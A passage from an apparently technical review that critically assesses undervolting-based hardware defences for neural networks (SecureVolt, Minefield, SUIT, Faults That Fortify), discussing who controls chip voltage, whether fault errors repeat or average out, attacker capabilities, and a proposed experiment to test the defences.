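of products would be wrong. A lower voltage would raise the rate, but the researchers don't show that the chip can reach 10% and keep running. In *SecureVolt*, the best rate for most networks was one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times lower.

### Who would control the voltage

Islam and colleagues recognise that the defence depends on control of the voltage, because "otherwise the defense can be simply disabled by the adversary". Malware that can restore the nominal voltage faces an ordinary detector, which it can already evade. They suggest two ways to prevent this.

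In the first, the detector is a separate co-processor, and one of the chip's voltage regulators takes commands only from it. This would stop malware regardless of its privileges, if no other software could reach the regulator. A regulator inside the chip would also leave no exposed wires for someone with physical access to tap. But this arrangement would require a new chip design, whereas Islam and colleagues present undervolting as a defence that needs no hardware changes. Existing processors only partly meet its requirements. *SUIT* (Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues, 2024), which develops a safer form of undervolting, reports measurements of several. Intel's Xeon server processors can give each core its own voltage, but voltage and clock speed change together, and Intel did not allow undervolting on the Xeon tested.

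The second suggestion is to run the detector in a trusted execution environment and have the operating system "grant exclusive control" of the regulator to it. But SGX, whose protected areas Intel calls enclaves, is designed for a hostile operating system. According to Wang and Oswald, the attacker in SGX's threat model also controls the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the computer), and can launch, pause or destroy enclaves. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) notes that enclaves run inside unprivileged processes, while changing the voltage takes privileged software. An SGX enclave would therefore need the operating system to change the voltage for it.

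An enclave does not secure the voltage against malware, whether or not the malware controls the operating system. If the malware has only the rights of an ordinary program, the operating system is still uncompromised and can deny it access to the voltage setting. The enclave may keep the detector's weights secret, but it adds no protection for the setting. If the malware has taken over the operating system, it can ignore the enclave's request to set the voltage, reverse the change later, or stop the detector from running at all.

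Arm's TrustZone looks like a better fit. It runs a small trusted operating system beside the ordinary one, and the chip's designer can reserve particular devices for the trusted side. These could in principle include the clock and voltage controls, which would close the route that CLKSCREW and VoltJockey used. Islam and colleagues don't discuss this option.

Even if only the defender could control the regulator, an attacker would still have some influence through heat. Juffinger and colleagues found that an Intel desktop processor tolerated 35 millivolts less undervolting at 88 °C than at 50 °C. That is nearly the width of the window in which the *SecureVolt* processor made faults. Malware can warm a processor by keeping it busy, so on such a chip it could push the detector towards more faults, or towards a crash, without changing the voltage. Heat had the opposite effect on the FPGAs that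 Salami and colleagues tested, so a designer has to measure its effect on each type of chip. Islam and colleagues say that the regulator should adjust to the temperature, but the temperature reading would then need protection as well.

A chip also slows down as it ages. Juffinger and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 15% over ten years of running hot, so a voltage calibrated in the factory would gradually produce more faults. The manufacturer therefore could not set the voltage permanently, and the owner would have to recalibrate the detector from time to time.

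Slow voltage changes are another obstacle. To protect the rest of the system, Islam and colleagues would lower the voltage just after the processor enters the enclave and restore it just before the processor leaves. One detection takes 7 microseconds. On the desktop processor that Juffinger and colleagues measured, a voltage change took 350 microseconds on average, 50 times as long. The detector would therefore need to handle many programs in one batch or have a core to itself, which Islam and colleagues also propose.

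Software could supply the noise instead. Islam and colleagues estimate that adding pseudo-random noise after every multiplication would take about 4 times the computing time and 5.7 times the energy, and they give this as a reason to prefer undervolting. But 4 times 7 microseconds is 28 microseconds, far less than a single voltage change takes. The generator they timed dates from 1969, and an attacker who saw enough of its output could predict the rest, so a secure one may take more time and energy. Even so, software noise may be the better choice for a detector this small, because nobody would have to protect the voltage.

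### Intel's lock on the voltage interface

Three groups of researchers reported software undervolting attacks on SGX, including Plundervolt, to Intel between June and August 2019. That December, Intel (2019) published an advisory that rated the problem as high severity and covered the sixth to tenth generations of Core processors and several Xeon families. Intel also gave computer makers new firmware. According to Intel's support page (2019), the updates work "by locking voltage to the default settings", and the vulnerability matters only on machines with SGX switched on.

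According to *Minefield* (Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, 2022), the lock disables the overclocking mailbox, an interface through which privileged software can change the voltage without changing the clock speed. Intel also changed remote attestation to check that the mailbox is off. Remote attestation is the procedure by which an enclave proves to someone elsewhere that it is running on a genuine, up-to-date processor.

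The undervolted malware detector uses the same mailbox. Islam and colleagues tested it on a fifth-generation processor, which is older than those covered by Intel's advisory. It also lacks SGX, which Intel introduced with the sixth generation, so the enclave version of the defence could not run on it. On the affected generations, installing the update blocks all undervolting, including the detector's.

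An owner could skip the update or reverse it, and Kogler and colleagues mention online guides that recommend doing so to save power. The detector could then lower the voltage, but so could any malware that had taken over the operating system, and the enclave would fail attestation. Newer machines don't solve the problem, because Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors with the eleventh generation and kept it on Xeon, where Juffinger and colleagues found a model that did not allow undervolting. The enclave proposal would therefore need Intel's cooperation, but Intel has moved away from offering SGX and undervolting together.

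The lock stops only software attacks, and Kogler and colleagues note that processors without a fully integrated voltage regulator remain exposed to *VoltPillager*, a hardware attack by Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020).

### *Minefield*, *SUIT* and voltage monitors

Kogler and colleagues wanted owners to be able to undervolt again without endangering enclaves. Their defence, *Minefield*, lets the attacker cause faults but makes it likely that the protected program will detect them in time. They assume an attacker who controls the operating system and the BIOS and has physical access to the circuit board.

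*Minefield* first looked for the instructions that fail earliest, testing 1,258 instructions and variants on five Intel processors with 26 cores in total. It found 12 distinct instructions that could return wrong results while the processor kept running. In 92.1% of the cases where another instruction failed, whole-number multiplication failed too. A multiplication with a known answer can therefore serve as a warning that other instructions may be failing. *Minefield*'s compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, inserts such multiplications throughout the program. The program performs each one twice, in two separate registers, and compares the registers at short intervals. If they differ, the program either stops or returns to an earlier checkpoint and tries again.

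The method works because an attacker cannot target a voltage fault precisely. The shortest undervolting period that Kogler and colleagues observed was 57.8 microseconds, in which even a slow processor executes tens of thousands of instructions. A fault aimed at one instruction is therefore likely to hit several canaries as well. With three canaries for every four ordinary instructions, *Minefield* stopped 99% of the attacks. The protected program took about two and a half times as long to run, but other programs ran at full speed.

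*Minefield* has two weak points. It assumes that the attacker cannot combine undervolting with single-stepping, a known technique for interrupting an enclave after every instruction, which would let the attacker avoid the canaries. Kogler and colleagues tried the combination and found that the machine easily froze. An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of going unnoticed and the attempts are independent, then at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability

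1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The program needs to count its failures and refuse to restart after too many. Kogler and colleagues concede that someone with access to the machine can erase some kinds of counter.

An undervolted malware detector could not use *Minefield* to protect itself. At an error rate of 10%, a single pair of canaries would disagree about 19% of the time, and each disagreement would stop the detector. At one fault per 100,000 multiplications, it would still stop within a fraction of a millisecond. *Minefield* could protect the other enclaves on the same machine, however. Intel would then have less reason to keep the mailbox locked, and the detector could use it. That would solve the compatibility problem, but malware with control of the operating system could still restore the nominal voltage.

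*SUIT*, by Juffinger and colleagues, instead prevents the faults. Today's processors follow a single table of safe voltages, one for each clock speed. The manufacturer has to set these high enough for the slowest instructions, although most others would work at lower voltages. *SUIT* adds a second table, with lower voltages, that the manufacturer tests without the fault-prone instructions. The processor uses this table only while those instructions are disabled. If a program tries to use one, the processor alerts the operating system, which temporarily raises the voltage or slows the clock, or does the same calculation with safer instructions.

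This works well for rare instructions. In a standard set of test programs, one such instruction appeared on average every 5 billion instructions. Integer multiplication is too common for this treatment because it can occur as often as once in 560 instructions, so it takes four clock cycles under *SUIT* instead of the three it takes on existing processors. The extra cycle slowed the test programs by 0.03% on average and by 1.6% at worst. Juffinger and colleagues combined measurements on real processors with simulation to estimate that *SUIT* as a whole would make a processor 20.8% more energy-efficient and 3.79% slower. *SUIT* requires hardware changes that no processor on sale includes.

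*SUIT* ensures that no instruction returns a wrong result, so it would remove the faults that an undervolting defence needs. But it does show what protected control might look like. The operating system chooses between two voltage tables, but the hardware enforces the conditions for using them, so even a hostile operating system cannot cause a fault by choosing badly. A manufacturer could conceivably add a third table that deliberately allows faults, and restrict it to one core that runs only the detector. That core would still need a way to confirm that its voltage was low, because a defence of this kind is at risk if the voltage returns to normal.

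An ordinary voltage monitor wouldn't help with that, because it raises an alarm when the voltage is too low or when timing faults appear. An undervolted defence needs an alarm for too few faults as well as too many. The detector could multiply numbers whose product is already known, as *Minefield* does, but confirming that faults still occur takes time when they are rare. At one fault per 100,000 multiplications, it would take about 300,000 correct products in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. A 2.2 GHz processor that finishes one multiplication per clock cycle would need 136 microseconds for this, about 20 times as long as the detection itself. At an error rate of 10%, 29 multiplications would be enough. The test multiplications would also have to fail about as often as those in the network. No published defence of this kind includes such a check.

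### Undervolting only during training

The other option is to undervolt only during training, so that the defence no longer depends on the voltage setting when the attacker arrives. In *Faults That Fortify*, published in August 2026, Omidi and colleagues undervolt a GPU while it trains a network, then run the trained network at nominal voltage, where the GPU makes no timing faults. They assume a white-box attacker who alters the network's inputs and a defender who controls only the training hardware. Their threat model excludes fault-injection attacks.

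Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. With η for the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, and ∇L for the gradient of the loss, Omidi and colleagues write a step on the undervolted GPU as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(∇L(wₜ) + δₜ)

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, and δₜ collects all the small errors that the low voltage causes along the way. Many training methods add noise on purpose, because it can stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The researchers expect δₜ to have a similar effect without any extra computation. They suggest that it may steer training towards a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, but they did not measure flatness.

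The experiments used a physically undervolted NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. For each network, the voltage stayed throughout at the lowest level at which training reliably finished. The networks were LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, all small by current standards, and the images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Omidi and colleagues trained each network with standard training and with adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples. They did each once at nominal voltage and once undervolted, starting both runs from the same initial weights and random seed. The researchers then attacked all the networks at nominal voltage with PGD, using 100 steps and increasing the permitted change until accuracy approached zero.

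The undervolted version was more accurate under attack in every comparison, with both kinds of training. The gap grew as the attacks became stronger, and after adversarial training it was widest at medium to large changes. Omidi and colleagues present these results as curves and state no average gain. The benefit was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks. Omidi and colleagues think that deeper networks absorb more of the errors. If so, the much larger networks now in use might benefit less. They plan to test larger models with more linear layers, which they expect to absorb fewer errors.

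### What the GPU experiment leaves open

The main doubt is whether the low voltage caused the improvement. As described earlier, nearly all the faults were in the mantissa, where most do little harm, and Omidi and colleagues don't report how many operations failed in their billion repetitions. LeNet needs roughly 400,000 multiplications to process one digit and about three times as many to learn from it. One pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would then take

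60,000 × 3 × 400,000 = 72 billion

multiplications. If one in a billion went wrong, about 72 small errors would enter training on each pass. The true rate may be far higher, but the case for a "pervasive" source of noise depends on a number that nobody has published.

Two training runs that differ by a single rounding error can end with different weights. They may then also differ in robustness, but there is no reason for one to be consistently better. To distinguish this variation from a real benefit, the researchers would need to train each network many times with different seeds and compare the averages. They matched the seeds within each pair of runs but don't report repeating the pairs.

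They also report no control for the ordinary variation between GPU runs. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Because each addition is rounded, the last digits of the sum may change too, even at nominal voltage and with the same seed. These differences appear in the mantissa, like most of the faults. Training each network twice at nominal voltage with the same seed would show how much two such runs normally differ. Another useful control would add random errors of the same size in software. If that gave the same robustness, low voltage would be just one way of producing the noise.

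The consistency of the results counts in their favour. Three networks and two kinds of training gave at least six comparisons. If each were a fair coin toss, all six would favour undervolting only one time in 64. That is encouraging for a first experiment, but the comparisons share a GPU, an attack and perhaps a seed, so they may not be independent.

PGD was a reasonable attack to choose, but it is only one of many. If a network makes no random errors when deployed, PGD can use its exact gradient, so the attacker does not need EOT and random faults cannot make the network look more robust than it is. However, gradients can also shrink towards zero for other reasons, and Omidi and colleagues report no C&W attack, no black-box attack and no images transferred from another network. Their PGD step was fixed at 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost the whole permitted change when the limit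 is 2/255, so it may have been too coarse at the smallest limits. Running several kinds of attack on the trained weights would take little computation and no undervolted hardware.

The reported power savings also call for caution, because they may well have been calculated rather than measured. Omidi and colleagues describe no power meter or measuring procedure, and their figures closely match the savings expected if power varies with the square of the voltage. The 38.8% saving for LeNet and MobileNetV3 is almost exactly what this rule predicts. For VGG-6, the rule predicts a 34.1% saving from an 18.8% cut in voltage, and the reported saving is 33.9%. Omidi and colleagues attribute the savings to voltage alone, since the clock speed stayed the same. But a graphics card also uses power for its memory and fans, which lowering the core voltage does not affect in the same way, so the saving at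 the wall socket would probably be smaller.

### Trust in the training hardware

If undervolting during training does make a network more robust, that robustness is stored in the weights. An attacker cannot remove it by restoring the nominal voltage, because the deployed network already runs at that voltage. The device also keeps its full safety margin, and its manufacturer can lock the voltage, as Intel did, or install monitors that flag every timing fault as an attack. An attacker who lowers the voltage can still make the network err, as they could with any network.

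The defence still depends on who controls the hardware during training. Companies often train on rented GPUs, and Wang and Oswald observe that fault attacks on GPUs frequently use voltage and power controls that software can reach. A dishonest provider, or an intruder with control of the driver, could secretly keep the GPU at nominal voltage. Ordinary accuracy would not reveal this to the customer, since Omidi and colleagues found that networks trained at low voltage also reach full accuracy. Someone with the same access could also lower the voltage further. Random faults might then ruin the training run, which the customer would notice, but carefully timed faults might damage the weights more subtly. Omidi and colleagues tested neither case.

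The customer has one advantage over the owner of an undervolted malware detector. After training, the customer can test the finished weights on trusted hardware for as long as necessary, and can reject a network that is less robust than expected without knowing what happened to the voltage. A detector that depends on low voltage during inference can pass every test and still lose its protection later if the voltage rises.

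That advantage depends on keeping training separate from use. Omidi and colleagues motivate their work partly with drones, wearable devices and autonomous vehicles, which increasingly adjust their networks after deployment. A device that trains itself at low voltage after deployment must be able to change its own voltage, and an attacker who takes over its software may be able to change it too.

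## Can the attacker learn the errors or average them out?

Of the two original undervolting defences, the one by Majumdar and colleagues relies on errors that repeat, while the one by Islam and colleagues relies on errors that vary from run to run, so evidence for one assumption is evidence against the other. An attacker with access to the chip can exploit either kind of error, by learning those that repeat or averaging out those that vary.

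### Do the same errors come back?

Majumdar and colleagues say undervolting errors differ between chips but repeat within a chip. They cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves. Neither of the two cited works studied a neural-network accelerator. One used the error-correcting circuits of Itanium processors, and the other attacked SGX.

The strongest evidence that errors repeat comes from memory. Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2019), in *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories*, lowered the memory voltage of three FPGA boards step by step and recorded which bits failed. Bits that failed at one voltage also failed at every lower voltage, and more bits failed as the voltage fell. *MoRS* (2021) reports that the number and location of memory faults stayed mostly the same between runs. *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019)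 treats the locations as fixed for a given memory and voltage. The latter two papers reuse published fault maps, so they add little independent evidence.

If memory behaves this way, an attacker who maps the faulty bits near the crash point has also mapped every bit that fails at a higher voltage. Keeping the voltage secret would then hide only how much of the map applies. But the map would be of little use against another chip. *MoRS* reports that fault locations vary significantly even between FPGAs of the same model, and *LEGaTO* (2019) gives 254 faults per megabit at the crash point for one board and 60 for another of the same model.

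But the undervolting defences rely on errors in arithmetic, and a map of faulty memory bits doesn't show which multiplications go wrong. FPGA boards can power the memory and the logic separately, and Majumdar and colleagues lowered the supply voltage to the multipliers and other logic.

In their 2020 study of image classifiers, Salami and colleagues undervolted the logic on three boards. They averaged ten runs for every result and found negligible variation between runs. Accuracy could be this steady whether or not the same operations failed each time. In the earlier example of an inference with 40,000 wrong products, the number of wrong products would typically vary by only half a percent even if every fault fell in a new place. None of these FPGA studies records which multiplications fail.

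On the laptop processor that Islam and colleagues tested, the same multiplication at the same voltage gave varying results. Of the three wrong answers they list, one was off by about one part in 20 million and another was 3.4 times the correct value. This is good evidence of randomness, but it comes from a single processor, and they acknowledge that timing faults should be systematic when voltage and temperature stay constant.

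A simple model shows how both accounts could be right. Suppose a signal reaches its register, on average, a time a before the clock samples it, and small changes in temperature and supply voltage shift its arrival by a typical amount j. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, then

P(fault) = Φ(−a/j)

A signal with a = 3j to spare arrives late about once in 740 runs. One with nothing to spare is late half the time, and one that is late by 3j on average fails almost every time. Slight undervolting would therefore cause mostly rare, random faults, and deeper undervolting would make some of them permanent. Even the random faults would have fixed probabilities, which an attacker could learn by running the chip many times, but the attacker could not predict a particular fault.

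An error profile learned under one set of conditions may not hold under another. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* describes a heat-chamber test in which warming one board by 30 °C cut its memory fault rate to less than a third. The effect on logic is more complicated because the parts of an FPGA respond differently to heat and voltage. *FPGA Energy Efficiency by Leveraging Thermal Margin* (2019) finds that circuits limited by their wiring behave differently from those limited by their logic, so a different path can become the slowest when the chip is cooler or the voltage lower. An attacker who studied a warm chip might therefore have the wrong profile for a cold one, and so might the manufacturer, whose fine-tuning depends on the same profile.

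### What averaging and retrying gain

Suppose an attacker runs a chip repeatedly on one image and measures a gradient each time. The measurement from run i is

gᵢ = g + b + rᵢ

where g is the gradient without errors, b is the shift that this chip adds every time, and rᵢ is a random shift with variance σ². If the random shifts are independent, averaging k runs reduces their variance to σ²/k but leaves b unchanged.

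An attacker measuring on the target chip has no reason to remove the fixed shift b, because it is part of the network under attack. An attacker measuring on another chip gets that chip's fixed shift instead, and averaging over runs does not remove the difference. For example, suppose the true gradient is 1, the random shifts have a typical size of 3, and the two chips' fixed shifts differ by 0.5. Averaging 25 runs reduces the random part of the error to 0.6 and the total error to about 0.78. Averaging 900 runs reduces the random part to 0.1, but the total error is still 0.51. The attacker could buy more chips and average over those as well, which would produce an attack suited to the typical chip, but neither group tested this.

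Averaging is less effective if successive runs share some of their errors, for example because the temperature hardly changes between them. If the correlation between any two runs is ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With ρ = 0.1, averaging 25 runs is about as accurate as averaging 7 independent ones. The attacker would have to spread the runs over a longer period or accept a less accurate average.

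The noise that Islam and colleagues simulated was modest. They ran each test image through the faulty network 100 times and measured how much the probability of each class varied. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, at the fault rate they consider best, the average variance was 0.0068. Its square root is 0.08, so a typical probability moved by about 8 percentage points between runs. An attacker who saw the probabilities could reduce this variation to under 2 points by averaging 25 independent runs. These figures are for ordinary images, and images near the boundary between two classes may well vary more.

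An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries. If an image receives the wrong label 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the attacker needs about 65 runs to be 95% sure of identifying the more common label. A black-box attack such as HopSkipJump compares many slightly different images near the decision boundary, so random errors could make it need many more queries. Fixed errors would not require these extra queries, because the chip would give the same answer to the same image every time.

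Random errors also let an attacker simply try again. Suppose the defence catches a certain image with probability 0.9 on each try, independently. The chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the errors are fixed, repeating the same image doesn't help the attacker, because a chip that catches it once will always catch it. The attacker has to try different images. If 20 images each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 88%, and any image that succeeds will keep working on that chip.

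A published detection rate of 90% could mean that the defence catches each image nine times in ten, or that it always catches 90% of the images and never catches the rest. To tell which, a researcher has to submit the same images repeatedly and report the results for each image.

Retrying helps the attacker only where one success is enough. The 20 tries above would also set off about 18 alarms, and a login system could lock the account after three. A car captures a road sign in many successive video frames and can classify it by majority vote. If each of 20 frames has an independent 0.1 probability of misleading the car, the chance that more than half mislead it is less than one in a million. The defender can average over random errors too, although every extra pass uses energy.

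### Attackers with a different chip

Majumdar and colleagues tested their detection design against two attackers who knew about it. The first had no access to the hardware and added random errors to the model while preparing each image. The second had unlimited use of a device with the same defence but a different error profile. Both used the C&W attack on ImageNet pictures, and every image they produced fooled the network when it ran without errors. The researchers then ran the images on another simulated device.

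| Share of attacks detected, by error rate | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who added random errors | 88% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Attacker who used another device | 81% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Detection was perfect at an error rate of 2%, but at that rate the tuned network mishandled about one ordinary input in five. At 0.2%, the attacker with another device got 19 images in 100 past the detector. If five different images each had an independent 19% chance, at least one would get past the detector about 65% of the time.

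Having another device seems to help the attacker a little. Majumdar and colleagues don't give the number of images for this test. If they used 100, as they did for their other attacks, a gap of 7 points could easily arise by chance. But the attacker with the device did at least as well as the one without it at every error rate.

Neither attacker used the target device, so the test measures how well an attack transfers from one error profile to another. That is relevant to someone who puts stickers on a road sign and has never had access to the cars that will pass it, but not to someone who wants to fool a classifier on their own phone, perhaps to get past an identity check. If the phone's errors repeat, its owner can prepare images on the same chip that will classify them.

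Such an owner would need an image that gets the same wrong label from both of the detector's passes, at nominal voltage and undervolted. If the errors are fixed, this means fooling two unchanging networks at once. Crossbar experiments by Roy and colleagues suggest that a matching copy could help considerably, since in their white-box tests it removed most of the protection that the hardware had given against an unaware attacker. Undervolting may behave differently, but the published tests don't include an attacker with a matching copy.

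The simulation may also have made the devices too different from one another, because it placed errors at random. Chips of the same model share a circuit design, which determines many of their slowest paths. Islam and colleagues explain the bits that never failed on their processor by the layout of the multiplier, so other chips with the same multiplier should show a similar pattern. An attack could therefore transfer better between two real chips than between two simulated ones. Manufacturing differences make real chips less alike, and only a test on several physical chips would show which effect is larger.

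### Warning signs in *SecureVolt*

Islam and colleagues found that their networks resisted white-box attacks better than black-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker knows more. They believe that the faults disturb the gradient at every step of a white-box attack but affect a black-box attack less, because it never uses the network's internal values. This closely matches the stochastic gradients that Athalye and colleagues warned about. If the explanation is correct, the faults protect the network partly by disrupting the attacker's search, and averaging gradients over many runs (EOT) should restore some of the attack's strength.

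The anomaly is small in some of the tests. At the best fault rate for each attack, C&W left accuracy 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than HopSkipJump did on four of the five networks when both attacks used straight-line distance. The gap was wider for PGD, at about 11 points on LeNet-5. But HopSkipJump, the black-box attack, was allowed larger changes, which could account for part of the difference. Its limit on straight-line distance was 3.5, compared with at most 2.5 for PGD.

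The tests with larger changes give a clearer sign. Under the version of C&W that limits the change to any single pixel, LeNet-5 with faults stayed about 78% accurate as the limit rose to 1, even after the network without faults had failed almost completely. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they do in the researchers' description of C&W, a limit of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could then be right more than about 10% of the time. An accuracy of 78% would therefore mean that the attack had failed to find changes that certainly existed.

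On AlexNet, attackers also did better when they ignored the faults. At a fault rate of one in 100,000, C&W images prepared on the faulty network reduced its accuracy to 81%, while those prepared on an error-free copy reduced it to 77%. For HopSkipJump, the figures were 80% and 69%. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the error-free copy, so knowing about the faults should never weaken an attack.

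The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 raise a different problem. All the attacks in this table measure straight-line distance.

| Fault rate | Ordinary images | White-box C&W | Black-box HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 70.9% | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69.8% | 66.0% | 38.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.1% | 11.3% | 66.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21.4% | 8.5% | 17.7% |

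The network's best accuracy is about 66% against either attack, but it reaches this at a different fault rate for each. A defender has to choose one voltage before knowing which attack will be used. Against an attacker who can use both, the network's accuracy would be at most 38%, and it would be 11% if the defender chose the higher of the two fault rates. Reporting the best rate separately for each attack hides this lower accuracy.

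The C&W column is also hard to explain. When the fault rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, accuracy on ordinary images falls by less than 2 points, but accuracy under attack falls from 66% to 11%. If random faults protect the network by confusing the attacker, ten times as many should confuse the attacker more. Islam and colleagues attribute the higher fault rate for LeNet-5 to the number of layers, but that cannot explain why the same network needs different rates against different attacks.

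In a few cases, the network was more accurate under attack than without it. At the highest fault rate, ResNet-50 correctly classified 25.7% of ordinary images but 32.0% of images altered by one version of the HopSkipJump attack. Either the two figures come from different sets of images or the attack was not working properly.

The paper describes no EOT attack. Islam and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and found that increasing this to as many as 150 repetitions changed average accuracy by less than one point. The repetitions make the measured accuracy more reliable, but they don't help the attacker choose a better image. Attacks that take many small steps already average out some of the noise, so EOT might not change the results much. However, for the noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues examined, averaging over 25 runs removed the entire advantage of the noise.

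### What the attacker may observe

How easily an attacker can learn or average the errors depends on what the device reveals.

| Observation | What it can reveal | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Which class wins, and roughly where one class ends and another begins | Anyone who can submit images |
| Scores or probabilities | How far the errors move the answer, even when the label stays the same | Users of a service that reports them |
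| Repeated answers to one image | How much of the error is random | Anyone who can submit an image more than once |
| Power | How far the voltage has fallen | The device's owner, or a co-tenant with a sensor |
| Temperature | Whether faults are becoming more or less common | The owner, or software that can read the sensors |
| Clock frequency | Whether the voltage is low enough to cause faults | The owner, or software that can read the clock settings |

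Power is a better guide to voltage than to temperature. On Salami and colleagues' boards, warming the chip by 18 °C changed its power by less than half a percent. The voltage falls by about 5% from the top of the critical region to the bottom, which should cut dynamic power by about 10%. An attacker with a good power meter could therefore estimate where the voltage lies within that region, but would need to measure the temperature separately.

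The clock frequency matters because a slower clock gives late signals time to arrive. The accelerators ran without loss of accuracy at 333 MHz at the bottom of the safe voltage region, and could still do so at 200 MHz at the crash point. An attacker who knows only the voltage therefore cannot tell whether the chip is making errors.

A co-tenant can observe a chip's power without physical access, using a voltage sensor like the one in *DeepStrike*. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) used such a sensor to recover information about the images that another tenant's accelerator was processing (*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*). Multiplying a pixel value with more binary 1s switches more transistors and draws more current, so the readings contain a rough copy of the image.

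Etim and colleagues averaged out the noise by taking about a million samples per image. They gave the recovered images to seven trained classifiers. For each of the six high-contrast images, at least one classifier identified the image correctly, but none identified any of the three low-contrast images. An attacker would not know which of the seven was right, and no single classifier identified more than four of the nine images.

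The researchers acknowledge that their conditions favoured the attack. The victim circuit was one filter of a network's first layer, with no other workload running. They amplified its signal and slowed its clock to between a quarter and a twelfth of the speed typical of cloud accelerators. Collecting the data took about 33 minutes per image. Amazon still rents each of its FPGAs to one customer at a time, so the attack would not yet work there.

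Etim and colleagues showed that a neighbour can extract fine detail from a shared supply by averaging many readings. However, they recovered images rather than faults, and their study did not involve an undervolted accelerator. Telling a faulty multiplication from a correct one would be much harder, and they did not attempt it.

The researchers also tested a defence of their own and reported that it failed. It replaces each pixel value with a nearby one that has a different number of 1s, using the same table for every image. On the six high-contrast images, the smallest version cut correct identifications from 16 to 6 out of 42. But in a simulation on 50,000 images, the defence lowered the accuracy of one attacking classifier, a VGG-19, only from 63.6% to 60.6%, while it lowered the accuracy of the victim's own VGG-19 from 72.4% to 28.5%.

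The attackers in that comparison did not know about the defence. Etim and colleagues then briefly retrained the attacking classifiers on altered images. Against the strongest version of the defence, all five types of classifier improved, one of them from 45.5% to 56.5%. Against the weaker versions, which had barely hindered the attackers, two of the five did slightly worse after retraining. The researchers conclude that a fixed, public rule is only obfuscation, and recommend changes that are random or depend on the image.

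An undervolted chip with repeatable errors also alters every computation in a fixed way. Its error profile is not public, but an attacker who can learn it from the chip could retrain in the same way.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure the errors and attack the network on the same physical chips. It would need at least ten chips of the same accelerator model, powered separately from the processor that controls them so that lowering their voltage does not crash it. The researchers would first run the same images thousands of times on each chip, at several voltages and controlled temperatures, and record which operations fail. They could then calculate how much of the error repeats between runs, between days and between chips.

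They would then attack one chip with images prepared in five ways:

1. on an error-free copy of the network;
2. on one other chip of the same model;
3. on several other chips, averaging over all of them;
4. on the target chip, using a single run for each gradient;
5. on the target chip, averaging over more and more runs until the attack stops improving.

Every attack should have the same limit on changes to the image, and the defender should commit to one voltage in advance. The researchers should also attack the same weights at nominal voltage, because fine-tuning alone may account for some of the protection. Comparing undervolting with random errors of the same size added in software would show whether it offers anything beyond noise.

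If accuracy is high against adversarial images made on other chips but collapses when the attacker makes them on the target chip, the defence works only against attackers without access to the device. If the attack fails with one run per gradient but succeeds when the attacker averages several, the random errors only slow the attack. The evidence for the defence would be strong if accuracy under attack stayed well above that of the same weights at nominal voltage, however many runs the attacker averaged, and if black-box attacks did no better.

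With 1,000 images, the measured accuracy would be within about 3 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. Attacking every image with 100 steps, and averaging 25 runs at each step, would need 2.5 million passes through the network. At 100 passes a second, that would take about seven hours on one chip, which is far more practical than the simulations that limited earlier tests of hardware noise. Repeating the attacks a month later, and again in a cold room, would show whether a learned error profile stays useful as the chip ages and its temperature changes.

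## What an attacker gains by moving the voltage

Undervolting protects a network only while the chip makes roughly the right number of errors. An attacker who wants the network to misread a particular image can raise the supply voltage, which removes the errors, and the network then mislabels adversarial images again. An attacker who wants to put the network out of service can lower the voltage, which adds errors until the network mislabels ordinary images as well or the device crashes.

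### AlexNet at different fault rates

Islam and colleagues simulated several fault rates, each corresponding to a voltage, but never changed the voltage of a defended device. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on images altered by the version of the C&W attack that limits straight-line distance.

| Fault rate | Ordinary images | Attack built at this fault rate | Attack built on an error-free copy |
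|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.50% | 10.05% | 10.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 86.04% | 14.72% | 35.20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 84.83% | 81.09% | 77.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75.62% | 24.76% | 64.33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19.26% | 20.91% | 29.17% |

The two attack columns describe different attackers. For one, the researchers made new attack images at each fault rate, so the fall in accuracy from 81.09% to 14.72% shows what an attacker gains by raising the voltage and then building the attack on the altered device. For the last column, they made the images once, on an error-free copy, and tested them at every rate. This is closer to an attacker who prepares an image elsewhere and raises the voltage just before using it. Accuracy then falls from 77.08% to 35.20% when faults become ten times rarer, and to 10.05% when they stop.

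Both attackers do best by removing the errors completely, which doesn't require knowing how the chip's errors occur. The network then performs like an undefended one, so the owner loses only the protection the defence added. That could still be a serious loss if the owner left out other protections because they had the defence.

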